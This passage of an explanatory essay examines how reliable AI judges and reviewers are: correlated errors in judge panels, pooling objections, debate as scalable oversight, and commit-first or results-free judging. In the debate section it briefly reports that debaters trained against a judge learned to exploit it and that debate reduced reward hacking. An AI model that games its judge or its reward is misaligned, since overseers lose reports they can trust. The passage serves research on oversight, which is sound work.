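A correlation of 0.7 is realistic when the panel is one model asked several times. On a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons between answers, Yang and colleagues found correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models. Predictions of such panels' accuracy that assumed independent errors were typically off by 7.8 percentage points on these comparisons and 9.3 on another set. Predictions from the formula with the measured correlation were typically off by less than one point.

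One of the examples is less persuasive. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. But if a judge is wrong more often than right, taking the majority of several independent votes should make it slightly less accurate. The formula's close fit across many panels is better evidence.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. A simple formula gives the number of independent judges that a panel of n is worth:

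effective number = n / (1 + (n - 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. However, a developer would need some questions with known answers to find out which member was best. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

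Newer and more accurate judges can share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 comparisons between answers. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges (3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56)).

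Adding weaker models can make a panel more varied without making it more accurate. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open-weight ones, producing a panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. Its majority was right 91.5% of the time on the same comparisons, slightly less often than the three leading models alone. On a second set of comparisons, about safety, the larger panel was right more often, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%. The effective number of judges describes how much random error a panel averages out, and it doesn't predict accuracy by itself.

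Voting helps even less when all the judges share a weakness. In the JUPE experiments, 12 of the 14 judges were more likely to accept an answer when it came with a plausible explanation. A panel of those 12 would probably accept such answers more often too, and its agreement would make them look more reliable.

### Pooling objections

When reviewers pool their objections instead of voting on a verdict, the editor can act on a correct objection that only one of them raised. Suppose three AI reviewers read the tutoring report and only one opens the cited review. That reviewer rejects the report, but the other two accept it, so a majority vote accepts it. If they pool their objections, the editor sees the claim that the cited review contradicts the report and can check it in a few minutes.

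Pooling is most useful when reviewers find different errors. On the astrophysics papers, the citation errors caught by Skepthical and by Claude Code with the detailed prompt were almost uncorrelated (about 0.04). Separately they caught 46.7% and 26.7% of the errors, which at that correlation implies that together they caught about 60%. Most of the other pairs of systems that Zubeldia and colleagues compared were more correlated.

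Pooled lists are also longer, as in the tests by Litvak and by Nguyen and colleagues, and they contain every reviewer's false alarms. A sensible procedure would check each serious objection against the paper or the source, drop those that don't hold up, and only then ask for a verdict. This would let a correct objection count even if only a minority of reviewers raised it, without letting one mistaken reviewer veto a sound paper. The procedure's rejection rates for sound and unsound papers still need to be measured.

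### Debate between models

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge, which may be a person or a weaker model, picks one. Researchers hope that a wrong answer is harder to defend when an opponent is looking for its flaws. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, much as authors argue for their conclusion in a paper.

Experiments in 2024 gave mixed results. Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Kenton and colleagues found that when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge directly. Some of the benefit in the Khan study may therefore have come from debaters passing on evidence the judge couldn't see. In another 2024 experiment, described in *Confirmation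 bias* (2025), judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after reading a debate. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, and the gain was about 7 percentage points both for people with mainstream views and for sceptics.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a critic can help an AI judge. A strong model answered programming problems or visual logic puzzles, a critic said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In three of the five combinations of models, adding the critic lowered the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many right answers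 as before. The judge therefore got better at telling right answers from wrong ones instead of just rejecting more answers, which is an improvement on most warnings and strict prompts.

In the other two combinations the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge did less checking itself when a critic was present. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible. It also suggests that a critic could help with papers if it has opened the cited source and so has information the judge lacks, as long as the judge then checks the quoted passage itself.

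Elasky and colleagues also found that one critique gave most of the benefit and that later rounds of argument made no measurable difference. This helps overseers, because a single critique takes less work than a debate and gives a persuasive author no chance to reply.

A larger experiment from October 2026 was less encouraging about AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall was not quite statistically significant. Panels of three to seven AI judges did not significantly improve accuracy, whether they voted or discussed the question first. In panels of similar judges, a minority with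 the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it, but the pattern reversed in more diverse panels.

People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after these debates, but the debates may have helped less than that rise suggests. The percentages are consistent with 38 and 53 correct answers from 92 people, so accuracy after the debate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 68%, a range that includes the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the rise may have come from people losing confidence in a wrong belief and then guessing. The people who heard a single consultant did not improve, but they started at 51%, so guessing wouldn't have raised their accuracy.

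Debate doesn't remove the influence of presentation either. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, Brown University, 2026) found that presentation shifted human judges' verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points.

The best review format may depend on how strong the judge is. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreements together instead of trying to win. The weakest judges did about 6% better with this format than with debate. Stronger judges did about 3% worse, perhaps because they could learn from seeing the models argue against each other.

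Yang and colleagues recorded much larger gains, up to 32 percentage points, when they paired a weak judge with a strong one for several rounds of discussion. But their program counted an unreadable first reply as a vote for answer A, and they did not keep the replies, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the discussion.

Developers can also use debate during training. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which debate reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's feedback. In another experiment, training the debaters improved accuracy on mathematics problems, but they also learned to exploit the judge.

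### Hiding the results or the conclusion

Results-free review should be easy to try on an AI reviewer, because a program can remove the results from a paper and no colleague will have told the model about them. Yet no published study seems to have compared an AI reviewer's verdicts on the same papers with and without their results. *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* (2025) varied which sections of a paper it gave a model, but it did this for only one paper, and no version included the method without the results.

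The closest evidence comes from a test of models that judged research plans without seeing any results. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) took the hypotheses and experimental plans from 1,099 ICLR submissions. They had twelve models classify each plan as high or low in soundness, then compared the answers with the original reviewers' soundness scores.

| | Standard prompt | Strict prompt |
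|---|---|---|
| Weak plans rejected | 26.0% | 80.1% |
| Strong plans rejected | 8.2% | 63.8% |

Under the standard prompt, the models approved 74% of the weak plans. Results can't have influenced these approvals, because the plans didn't contain any, although appealing hypotheses may have. Hiding the results would therefore not be enough to make these models demanding reviewers.

The strict prompt told the models to classify a plan as low in soundness unless it was clearly strong. This mainly raised the threshold for acceptance. Using the earlier formulas, c rose from about -1.0 to 0.6, while d' fell from about 0.7 to 0.5. These figures are rough because they are calculated from rates averaged over twelve models. GPT-5.4, which had been the best at rejecting weak plans, rejected every plan.

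The original reviewers had read the whole papers, so some of the flaws they noticed may not have been visible in the plans. Ho and colleagues therefore asked machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the plans from the same text the models received. The models still approved 64.8% of the plans the researchers considered unsound.

Another procedure is to hide the conclusion at first. The judge reads the tutoring study's question, method and results, writes down what they show, and only then reads the study's conclusion. This might catch an overstated result, which results-free review can't do because the reviewer hasn't seen the results.

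A similar procedure, called commit-first judging, has worked for questions with a definite answer. The judge solves the problem before it sees the answer it has to assess, and accepts that answer only if it matches the judge's own. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) tested this on four small programming tasks, using a search that kept the highest-scoring programs. In two runs on one task, the ordinary procedure gave high scores to 90 and 93 faulty programs out of 96, and commit-first judging reduced both counts to zero. On another task, the judge's own solution was wrong, and commit-first judging increased the number of faulty programs with high scores from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75.

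A judge that wrongly thinks an interval from -1 to 5 establishes a gain would likewise approve the tutoring report whether or not it saw the conclusion first. Developers can test for this error in advance by giving the judge results tables without the rest of the report and asking what they show. Few developers are likely to be using the procedure already. Gozel examined 24 default judge set-ups in eight widely used software packages, and none made the judge commit to an answer first.

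An experiment could test whether results-free review helps AI reviewers. Researchers would write studies with sound and flawed methods, such as one in which pupils are assigned to tutoring at random and another in which teachers choose them. Each study would have two versions, one with a welcome result and one with an unwelcome result. One group of AI judges would read the whole study before assessing its method. Another group would assess the method before seeing the results and couldn't change its verdict afterwards. The first group would repeat Mahoney's experiment with AI reviewers, which has not yet been done. If that group's verdicts on the method didn't depend on the result, there would be no bias for results-free review to remove. If they did, results-free review would remove that bias, but researchers would still need to check whether the judges could distinguish sound methods from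 flawed ones equally well.

To test whether hiding the conclusion helps, researchers could use the eight versions of the tutoring report. One group of judges would read the whole report, and a second would write their own conclusion from the table before reading the rest. A third group would read the whole report and then reconsider their verdict, to check whether any benefit came just from more reasoning. Researchers would calculate d' and c separately for welcome and unwelcome conclusions under each procedure.

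In the earlier invented example, c was 0.54 lower for welcome conclusions. If hiding the conclusion halved that gap, the experiment would need nearly 500 reports in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, or somewhat fewer with matched versions. If c instead rose equally for welcome and unwelcome conclusions while d' stayed the same, the judges would only have become stricter, and raising the pass mark could achieve that with less effort.
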